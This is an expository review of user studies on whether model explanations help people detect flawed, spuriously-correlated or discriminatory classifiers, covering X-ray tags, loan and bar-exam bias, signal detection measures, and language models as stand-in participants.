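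SmoothGrad has a milder form of the same problem. When Adebayo and colleagues used it on tagged images with a network that didn't have the flaw, its maps still had a similarity of 0.53 to the ideal map for a flawed network.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that saliency maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But SmoothGrad's 0.39 is only weak similarity on their own scale, so the flawed and sound networks' maps did differ. That difference may still not look like a defect to anyone, and an overseer normally has no sound version of the network to compare with. Two sound networks would also produce somewhat different maps, and the measure means little without knowing how different.

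The researchers also tested two formats that aren't saliency maps. With TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as X-rays with tags, and the method estimates how strongly the network's score for a class responds to that concept. When the concepts included the tag or the stripes, TCAV distinguished the flawed networks from the sound ones. When they included only the finger joints, wrist and other parts that a radiologist would check, the two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable. A method that finds concepts automatically, by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

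Influence functions explain an output by ranking training examples by how much the network's error on a given image would change if each one had been missing from training. If the network is flawed and the image is tagged, the top-ranked examples tend to carry the tag too. The overseer still has to choose a tagged image and notice what the examples share. One common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the image, but it is misleading here because the count went up in the flawed networks.

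### Two hundred people and a recommendation

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and did not mention them to the other. In the control condition, participants saw the classifier's outputs without explanations.

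The table gives the median ratings. Asterisks mark the conditions that the researchers report as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who didn't know what to look for, and that among those who did, only the TCAV users rejected the flawed model. This is correct if "effective" means leading people to reject the model outright. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided overseer may well approve the model.

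But the explanations did affect people who hadn't been warned. All three lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model's median stayed at 4, so the flawed model was rated a point lower, whereas the control group's median was 4 for both. Influence functions lowered both medians to 3. They seem to have made people more doubtful in general, which would have looked like success in a study of only flawed models.

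TCAV's success is less clear than it first appears. Unwarned TCAV users rated the sound model 4 and the flawed model 3, while warned users rated them 3 and 2. The gap is one point in both groups, so the warning may only have made people rate both models lower. TCAV does look good compared with the warned control group, which rated the flawed model *above* the sound one. But that result is probably noise, since it is hard to see why a warning alone would make people prefer a flawed model, and this is a reason not to rely heavily on any single group's rating. Both of the researchers' statistical analyses compared explanations on one kind of model at a time, so they did not directly test whether an explanation widened the gap between the sound and flawed models.

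The earlier study gave more encouraging results for saliency maps. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, acting as quality testers, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. The sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with three saliency methods, and the model that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants also said the flawed model's maps did not highlight what they expected. A map that highlights bamboo instead of the dog is perhaps easier to recognise as wrong than one that highlights a small tag. However, everyone in that study saw maps, so we can't tell how they would have rated the flawed model without them. For the other defects tested, such as wrong labels in the training data, participants relied mainly on the visibly wrong outputs.

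A deployment rating also combines several judgements. Someone who gives a flawed model a 4 may have missed the defect, or may have noticed it and decided that it didn't matter. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A recommendation alone can't distinguish these people from those who didn't notice the bias.

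### Detecting better or objecting more

Signal detection theory is a standard way to test whether an explanation helps people tell bad outputs from good ones or just makes them more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for human oversight of inaccurate and unfair outputs. For unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which objections were correct.

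The theory assumes that the overseer forms an impression of how much is wrong with each case. Flawed models look worse on average, but a sound model sometimes looks worse than a flawed one. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes some threshold. An objection is a hit if the model is flawed and a false alarm if it is sound.

Two numbers describe the overseer. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions from flawed and sound models, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means that the overseer needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative one means that the overseer objects readily. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, the formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of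 signal detection theory measures*, are short:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose that overseers judge 100 flawed and 100 sound models. Without explanations, they object to 40 of the flawed models and 20 of the sound ones. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, sensitivity is −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59, and the criterion is about 0.55. The table compares these results with those for two hypothetical explanations.

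| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Correct decisions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Explanation A | 60% | 37% | 61.5% | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Explanation B | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

Both explanations raise the hit rate from 40% to 60%, so a study with only flawed models would show no difference between them. With explanation A, the overseers object more often, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell flawed models from sound ones) doesn't change. Their percentage of correct decisions still rises slightly. Only explanation B gives real uplift, meaning better performance than on the same task without the explanation.

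More objections can still be worth having if a missed defect would do serious harm, but the company could probably get them without explanations by telling its overseers to be stricter. When flawed models are rare, the trade-off is much worse than it looks in the table. If only 5 models in 100 are flawed, explanation A raises the number of flawed models caught from 2 to 3, and the number of sound models wrongly held up from 19 to about 35.

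The same method works with a five-point rating once the researcher decides which ratings count as objections. If ratings of 1 and 2 count, the hit rate is the share of flawed models' ratings that are 1 or 2, and the false alarm rate is the same share for sound models. Repeating the calculation with ratings of 1 to 3 as objections shows whether the result depends on that choice. A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z value, so researchers usually adjust it by half a case, such as by counting 0 false alarms in 50 as 0.5.

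Adebayo and colleagues' medians aren't enough to calculate d'. The warned TCAV users' median of 2 for the flawed model means at least half of them objected to it. Their median of 3 for the sound model is consistent with a false alarm rate anywhere from zero to about half. The case for TCAV depends on the true rate, so studies like this should report how many people chose each rating, separately for flawed and sound models.

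### Asking which features matter

Sixt and colleagues asked people whether each of five attributes was relevant to a model, rather than asking for deployment ratings. They generated images of two invented block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Nobody has prior knowledge of these animals, and the researchers could change any attribute while keeping the rest fixed.

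The researchers made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal. Colour helped to identify animals whose leg position was ambiguous. Block shape correlated with the type only when the legs already made the type clear. The trained network relied on both, though much less than on the legs. Changing the legs altered 41.7% of its outputs, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for shape.

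Each participant saw one of three displays. The baseline was a plain grid of 50 images, arranged by how confidently the network had called each a Peeky or a Stretchy. The counterfactual display showed images gradually changing until the network's output changed. The concept display highlighted regions that matched concepts extracted automatically from the network. The researchers removed people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding, which left 192 of the 240 participants. The table gives the percentage who classified each attribute correctly.

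| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall. They helped people find the reliance on legs and colour, but also led more of them to say wrongly that the model used the background. Averaged over the attributes, grid users had a hit rate of 79% and a false alarm rate of 17%, and counterfactual users had 91% and 25%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d') was about 1.8 for the grid and 2.0 for counterfactuals, while the response criterion fell from 0.07 to −0.33. These figures are rough because they pool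 different people and attributes, but they suggest that much of the improvement in finding relevant attributes came from people being more willing to call any attribute relevant.

The false alarms about the background occurred because the counterfactual images changed the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as they changed the colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally change only one concept, which would prevent this mistake.

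People who saw concepts did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They called the irrelevant attributes relevant about 75% of the time and the relevant ones relevant 37% of the time. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant judged the legs irrelevant because the display always highlighted at least the entire animal. Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape, since both occupy the same part of the image.

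The grid's good result also needs careful interpretation, because the grid shows which attributes go with which outputs, and an attribute can go with an output without influencing it. Clear Stretchies mostly had round blocks, so a network that used only the legs would also have classified mostly round-blocked animals as Stretchies. Almost all grid users correctly answered that shape was relevant, but many would probably have given the same answer about a network that did not use shape. The researchers did not test such a network, so they measured false alarms only about irrelevant attributes of a flawed model, not about a sound model.

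The test's designers also have to decide how much influence makes an attribute relevant. Changing the background altered 2.6% of outputs, not far below the 3.9% for shape. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant because it shifted the network's output in a consistent direction, whereas the background's effects were random. This rule is sensible, but a participant who called the background relevant wasn't entirely wrong.

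### Choosing between two models

A study can also make people choose between a flawed model and a sound one. They have to pick one however suspicious they are, so their criterion for calling a model flawed doesn't affect the result. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with two text classifiers that separated forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had learned from headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about religion. The other, trained on cleaned posts, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the one that worked better on the websites. The study had no group without explanations, but it is still good evidence because the defect appeared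 as odd words in the explanations, which people could recognise without training in machine learning.

Saliency maps of faces gave a very different result. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained a fair face-recognition network on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They also trained two biased networks, one that saw light-skinned faces only from the front and one that saw dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons between the networks' saliency maps. They chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when the biased network had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front. When it had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the *biased* network 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence did not consistently indicate which network was fair.

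The second result is more troubling than the first. If the maps had contained no information, people would have chosen at random. Instead, they apparently saw some difference between the networks and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The defect was also difficult to display, because it consisted of poses missing from the training data and a saliency map can only mark parts of the face shown. In practice, people rarely have two versions of a network to compare, so an overseer with a single set of maps would have had even less information.

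Mixed results like these are typical of saliency maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that the maps sometimes improved performance, but that null effects and even drops in performance were common. The choice of saliency method mattered surprisingly little, but the results depended heavily on what researchers compared the maps with. The maps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. However, Müller's AI-focused category combines predicting a model's outputs with detecting its biases, so this pattern doesn't show that the maps help with detection in particular.

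### When the overseer doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues' practical advice applies only to visible features that the overseer already suspects. They advise computing saliency maps on images that contain the suspected feature, for the class tied to that feature. With TCAV, the suspected feature should be one of the concepts. With influence functions, the starting image should contain it.

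This advice greatly weakens the case for using explanations. An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can paste it onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many outputs change. This spurious score is direct evidence that the model relies on the tag, and she doesn't need to interpret any maps. Explanations would still help where a feature is hard to edit cleanly. Otherwise, they would mainly help an overseer by suggesting features nobody had thought of, but Adebayo and colleagues found them weakest in that situation.

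Some studies give people an easier task that doesn't test whether they can notice a spurious feature unprompted. For example, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark spurious concepts in image models built to reason through concepts. The instructions explained spurious correlations with the example of wolves and snow, and for one of the two models the researchers had added potentially spurious concepts to the list. Picking a suspicious concept from a list is a useful skill, but it is easier than thinking of that concept unprompted.

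Software can also draw up the list. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that looks for features that raise or lower a classifier's confidence. The agent writes code to run an experiment on the classifier, proposes several hypotheses about its biases, and revises them as results come in. Its instructions give the example of a dog classifier that is more confident when the dog is white. In a case like this, the human overseer receives a specific claim, which anyone can check by testing the classifier on dogs of other colours.

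## Testing whether people notice a model's use of race, sex or a proxy

Testing whether people notice a model's use of race or sex is harder than testing whether they notice an X-ray model's reliance on a hospital tag. Few people would defend relying on the tag, but people disagree about when a model may use race or sex. A model can also discriminate through features that look ordinary. Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter must decide what participants should find and how to mark their answers.

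### What would count as noticing

An attribution for the invented bank's first loan model shows the problem directly by giving sex a score of −0.6. When the model is retrained without the sex entry, an accurate attribution instead gives short working hours a large negative score. An overseer will recognise this as discrimination only if she also knows that most applicants with short hours are women, a fact about the bank's customers that an explanation of the model won't normally include. A test of direct use therefore measures whether people take in what the display shows, but the results of a test of proxy use also depend on what they know about the world.

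The experimenter has more to prove with a proxy, too. Changing the hours on an application can show that the model relies on hours, but hours might be a fair guide to repayment. To prove that hours stand in for sex, the experimenter must also show that hours correlate with sex and that the model approves fewer women as a result.

Participants need to know whether they are judging one decision or the whole model, because the correct answer can differ. For the invented bank's applicant who earns $20,000, sex made no difference to the decision, but it does affect other decisions the model makes. An early experiment, in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, assessed software for both preventing and detecting discrimination in lending. It asked 215 people in the United States to act either as a bank clerk or as a citizen or policy adviser.

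Many studies ask participants how fair the model is, a question with no correct answer. Like a deployment rating, a fairness rating can't separate people who missed the defect from people who didn't mind it. But an experimenter can check the claim "the model would have approved a man with the same application" by changing the applicant's sex and running the model again. Asking about such claims also lets the experimenter include sound decisions and count false alarms. Both are needed to judge how reliably explanations help people detect discrimination, the subject of *Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025).

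### Four ways to explain a prediction about a defendant

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared four styles of explanation by collecting fairness ratings from 160 people who read predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. An influence explanation listed how much each feature, including race, counted towards the prediction. A demographic explanation gave reoffending rates for people who shared each of the defendant's characteristics. A case-based explanation described similar people in the training data, and a sensitivity explanation listed changes to the defendant's details that would have reversed the prediction.

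The researchers varied unfairness between models and between cases. They compared a model trained on the raw records with one trained on records they had processed to reduce racial bias. They also chose some defendants whose prediction would change if their race were changed and others whose prediction would stay the same.

Explanations of the individual case showed the difference between those defendants more clearly. This is fairly good evidence of detection, even though it comes from ratings. If the explanations had only made people more suspicious, ratings would have fallen equally for both kinds of defendant.

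Explanations of how the model works in general made people more confident that they understood it and led them to rate it as fairer. An overseer could easily mistake that confidence for a sign that the explanation had worked.

About a third of the participants considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it, which makes average ratings difficult to interpret. Suppose people rate a model 3 out of 7 if they notice that it uses race and object, and 6 otherwise. If one explanation leads everybody to notice, but a third don't object, the average is 4. If another leads only two-thirds to notice, and all of them object, the average is also 4, even though the first explanation is much better for detection. Random assignment should spread people's views on race evenly across large groups, but the number who noticed still can't be worked out from the average rating.

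### A lender that penalises women's colleges

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared direct and proxy bias in the same loan task. The researchers began with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a US lending website. The records don't include gender, because US law forbids lenders to consider it, so the researchers assigned each borrower a gender in a way that made 40% of the women and 60% of the men people who had repaid on time.

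For the proxy version, the researchers replaced gender with a university and included several women's colleges. All the universities were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so prestige could not explain a difference between them. The researchers also checked for other proxies and found that no other numerical feature had a correlation with gender above 0.014, compared with at least 0.27 for attending a women's college. They then trained simple models that add up weighted features, so they could explain each prediction with the model's actual weights.

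Each of 350 participants predicted whether ten applicants, five women and five men, would repay on time. For each applicant, they saw a profile, the model's prediction and, in some groups, coloured bars showing how much each feature had contributed to that prediction. The model always predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so its acceptance rate for women was 0.67 of the rate for men (0.4 ÷ 0.6). US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Nobody mentioned fairness to the participants until they had finished all ten predictions. They then rated their agreement with the statement that the system "was fair across different genders".

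The table shows what changed when participants had explanations. Asterisks mark effects that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Effect of adding explanations | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
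| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Women's acceptance rate ÷ men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Rated the outputs as predictable (1 to 5) | +0.14 | +0.69* |

People recognised the bias when the bars showed gender but not when they showed a university, even though the explanation was just as accurate and the model's predictions were just as unequal. Participants who weren't told about the link had to recognise a name such as Bryn Mawr as a women's college and then connect it with the model's unfavourable prediction for the applicant.

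Explanations also made people's decisions less fair in both versions. People who could see that the model penalised a college tended to hold it against applicants too. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Participants without explanations relied on their own opinions of the colleges, and sometimes dismissed mixed colleges that the model favoured.

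People who saw the gender bars thought the model was less fair, yet they accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of questioning it. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model. People who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to predict repayment or stay neutral. If someone answered "neutral" to protest against the model marking a woman down for her gender, the researchers counted that answer as rejecting her.

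The explanations raised accuracy by four points in the gender version and two in the university version. But the researchers estimated the correct answers from data in which they had made women less likely to repay, so going along with the bias was partly counted as correct. Anyone who measured only how well people and the model performed together would have recommended these explanations.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to simulatability. In the university version, explanations made people feel considerably better able to predict the model but no more likely to think it unfair. Nobody tested whether their predictions had actually improved. Still, the result shows that an explanation can make people feel they know what a model will do next while they miss a serious defect.

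### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told every participant that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, which failed the 80% rule. Some people in the university version also saw a chart of which colleges were associated with women. The others read a general warning about proxies, with postcode and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the change from the first round to the second.

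| Version and disclosure | Explanations? | Fairness rating | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: bias | No | −0.29 | +6 points |
| Gender: bias | Yes | −0.01 | +8 points* |
| University: bias | No | −0.21 | +3 points |
| University: bias | Yes | −0.43* | +7 points* |
| University: bias and college chart | No | −0.42* | +8 points |
| University: bias and college chart | Yes | −0.66* | +10 points* |

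The largest changes came when people saw the explanation and the chart and were told about the bias, probably because the explanation's bars showed that the model penalised certain colleges and the chart showed who attended them. Participants then began to object to the negative weight on women's colleges, though many who acknowledged the bias still answered "neutral" or agreed that the woman would be late. Some struggled to remember which colleges were which.

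However, the disclosures mostly offset the harmful effects of the explanations. People given explanations and both disclosures rated the university model 0.46 points less fair than people given neither. The ratio between the acceptance rates for women and men was only 0.03 higher, which was not significant. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the combination helps people recognise bias but not correct it.

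The results without explanations also give reason to doubt that the fairness rating measures whether people notice discrimination. Participants had just read that the model failed a standard test of discrimination, and had answered a question to check that they understood. Ratings still didn't fall significantly among those who saw neither explanations nor the college chart. Some must have known about the inequality and declined to call it unfair. One participant thought that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In the university version, people who trusted AI more in general also rated the model as fairer, but there was no clear link in the gender version.

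Every participant in the study received the disclosure about bias, so there is no way to tell how ratings would have changed in a second round without it. Participants had already answered questions about gender by then, which alone may have made some of them more alert. The study also had no fair model for comparison. The fall of 0.89 points in the gender version is probably real recognition, since it appeared with gender and not with university, but seeing a gender bar might have lowered ratings even for a model that gave gender almost no weight. These data can't distinguish higher sensitivity from a lower criterion for objecting.

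People who object to a model more often don't necessarily make fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations that highlighted protected features lowered fairness ratings. As ratings fell, people overrode the AI more often, even when this made the outcome less fair. They also cite work by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin (2023) on bidding in rental housing, where explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions even after the model and its explanations were removed.

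### Accurate details that distract

Goyal and colleagues' displays at least showed the feature responsible. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested displays of true statements that leave out the reason. They borrow the term "trust junk" from earlier work to describe material in an explanation that encourages trust without helping people assess the model.

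The model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, this rule is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to one of three displays. The final sample was 83 people. The baseline group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. A second group (27 people) also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group (28 people) saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the training data. Each participant reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would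 pass.

| Result | Fullest display | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Average satisfaction score for the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 |

The difference in agreement is about one candidate in eight. People with the fullest display also trusted the model more than the baseline group did, with an average score of 25.3 compared with 16.8.

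In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a problem with race or gender. In the groups with more information, fewer people mentioned such a problem, and fewer felt that anything important was missing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 and the other two groups rated it at 4.8, a significant difference. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics tended in the same direction, but the differences were not significant.

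The groups were small, so with 12 people out of 28, the true proportion who would notice a problem could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 61%. The baseline group may also have been more suspicious without being better at detection. Nobody in any group described the model's rule correctly, and only three people, one from each group, were even partly right about which factors affected its output. The study could have tested for this extra suspicion by showing the same displays for a fair model and checking whether the baseline group complained about race just as often.

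No display showed that race and gender decided the outcome. They appeared in the profile alongside grades, test scores and other entries that the model didn't use, and the researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the rule. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can make people less critical. It didn't measure how many people would have noticed the discrimination if they had seen an accurate feature attribution.

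For the similar candidates, Correll and colleagues displayed whether each had really passed the exam, and many Black men had. If the display had shown the model's predictions instead, every similar Black man would have appeared as a fail. A small design choice like this can matter a lot, so anyone testing explanations by example should check whether participants will see real outcomes or the model's predictions, because only the model's outputs are evidence about the model.

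### Finding the disadvantaged group without understanding the measure

An overseer can also check a model using summary statistics about its outputs. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard describing a system that suggests vacancies to candidates, with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The researchers generated 10,000 candidate records and built in biases involving age, gender and language fluency, so they knew what participants should find.

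FairAware doesn't explain how the system reaches a suggestion. It compares groups on four measures:

- how far the group's rate of receiving suggestions is from the average rate
- the group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group
- how often similar candidates receive the same result
- how often changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, would change the result

The dashboard also combines the measures into one overall score, using weights the user can adjust. The measure based on changing an attribute is the experimenter's own test for direct use of that attribute, and participants see the result as a percentage.

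Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. This answer can be marked right or wrong, which makes it stronger evidence than a fairness rating. But the question was easy, because the home page showed each group's scores and another page ranked the groups. Reading a ranking correctly is useful for an auditor, but it doesn't show that the person would have thought to check that attribute.

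The participants found the bias without understanding the tool very well. Verheyden and colleagues tested understanding with nine questions, and the median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Questions that asked people to predict how the dashboard would behave made up 36% of the marks. Time spent on the task was the only measure that significantly predicted who identified the bias. How well people thought they understood correlated with their previous familiarity with the subject, not with their test scores.

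In this study, people who scored poorly on understanding could still detect a bias, because the display gave them the comparison they needed. But with 70 participants, the study could have missed a modest link between understanding and detection. The questions were also about the dashboard, so the study doesn't compare how well people predict a model with how well they find its defects.

### Comparing attributions with measured bias

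Discrimination is often a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't capture. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure it for each output of models that detect hate speech. They replace the words that identify a social group with words for other groups, then record how much the model's confidence in its original output changes.

Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 50% when it is about Christians and 60% when it is about Jews. The average for the other two groups is 55%. The individual unfairness of the first output is the difference between 80% and 55%, which is 25 points.

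An experimenter could use this scale to check people's suspicions by asking them to rate how biased each output is and correlating their ratings with the measured bias. Unlike general ratings of fairness, these ratings could be checked against a measurement. Rating every output one point more biased wouldn't change the correlation, so general suspicion wouldn't improve a person's score. For the same reason, the correlation couldn't show whether people object at a sensible level of bias, since an overseer could rank the outputs perfectly and still approve all of them.

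Wang and colleagues tested whether the attributions themselves contained information about unfairness, without asking anyone to interpret them. For each attribution, they took the largest score, positive or negative, given to a word identifying a social group, then calculated how these scores correlated with individual unfairness. They did this for 16 variants of common attribution methods and for biases involving race, gender and religion.

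The best methods tracked the measured bias well across models. For BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained for the task, the best method was occlusion, which removes a word and records how the output changes. This is unsurprising, because the researchers measured the bias in a similar way, by replacing a word and recording the change. For Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the best methods used gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each word.

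How a method summarises its calculations made a large difference to its performance. A gradient method produces many positive and negative numbers for each word. Averaging them did much worse than measuring their overall size, which ignores the signs. The average is meant to show whether a word pushed the output towards "toxic" or away from it, and Wang and colleagues think it performed badly because of errors about this direction. An overseer who only needs to know whether a group's name mattered may be better off with a display that leaves out the direction.

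More faithful methods were not consistently better at revealing bias, as judged by the scores on a few known words. But Nofshin and colleagues found that people spotted a forbidden feature best with the most faithful attributions. The results are compatible because the second study tested what people notice in a whole display. Still, the difference is a reason to test a method on the defect in question before relying on its general faithfulness score.

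Wang and colleagues' method needs a list of words that identify social groups, so it tests only whether a model uses those words. A comment's dialect can suggest its writer's race without any such word, and the method would then have nothing to score. Earlier work cited in the paper also showed that developers can train a model to give sensitive features low attribution scores while it continues to discriminate. But Wang and colleagues found that the attributions could still reveal biased outputs in models trained to rely less on the sensitive words.

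Attributions that identified biased outputs were not a reliable way to choose the fairest of several models. An explanation format that helps people judge single decisions therefore may not help them audit a whole model. Which model is fairest also depends on how fairness is defined, so a participant's choice can be right by one measure and wrong by another. In one experiment, researchers trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped. The average effect of changing a racial term fell from 3.2 points to 0.5, but the gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed grew from 10.0 points to 18.5.

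## Replacing human participants with language models

Experiments with people can compare only a few explanation formats at a time, because each format needs its own participants. Hase and Bansal's whole study produced 2,166 predictions. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a language model make the predictions instead, and collected about 490,000 for around $7. At that price, researchers can test many formats on several models and datasets, and repeat the tests whenever they change how an explanation is displayed.

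A language model can replace the human participant in either kind of test. It can predict the explained model's outputs in a simulation test, or do the overseer's job of judging whether an output is acceptable in a detection test. The results apply to human overseers only if the language model responds to explanations much as people do.

### What a trained agent can find in an explanation

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, an earlier method that uses small machine-learning models, called agents, instead of language models. Researchers first build a large set of examples, each pairing exactly the information a participant would see with the correct answer to the question. They train an agent on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They train a separate agent for each explanation format and compare the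 agents' accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the agent saw a person's data with an explanation and predicted the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it also saw the output and had to say whether that output would rise if one feature increased. In the data-bug task, it had to say whether a model's training data contained a particular error. To create the error, the researchers took 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 and changed their ages to 38, the average. Only some of the datasets had the error, so this detection task included sound cases.

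For forward simulation, the researchers compared the agent with Hase and Bansal's participants. They recruited 80 people for each of the other two tasks, 20 per display. These participants practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

SHAP is a feature attribution method that divides a model's output among the input features. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a simple model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can inspect the curves directly. The agent's figures come from its largest training set or, for the data bug, from displays covering 1,000 people.

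| Task | Display | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
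| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The formats that helped the agent most also helped people most, but small differences between formats didn't carry over to people. In the counterfactual task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though not significantly. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on large, statistically significant differences between agents.

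The agreement on forward simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent saw an explanation of the item it had to predict, so with LIME it could nearly work out the answer by adding up the weights. Hase and Bansal hid the explanations during their forward test to prevent this. The figures given here for Hase and Bansal also match their results for tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual tests.

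The other two tasks give direct evidence that the explanation format with the best prediction score may not be the best for detection. In the counterfactual task, people had to say how a change would affect the output, and they did best with LIME and much worse with SHAP. SHAP was better than LIME for finding the data bug, and LIME was not significantly better there than showing the outputs alone.

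The reversal has a plausible explanation. A LIME weight shows which way the output moves as a feature increases. A SHAP score measures how much the feature's current value contributed, and it can be positive even if a higher value would lower the output. But a scatter plot of SHAP scores for 1,000 people may show something odd at age 38. The evidence is limited because different people did each task and the bug was an error in the data, not reliance on a forbidden feature. The practice round had also taught everyone what the bug looked like, so the study didn't test whether anyone would notice it unprompted.

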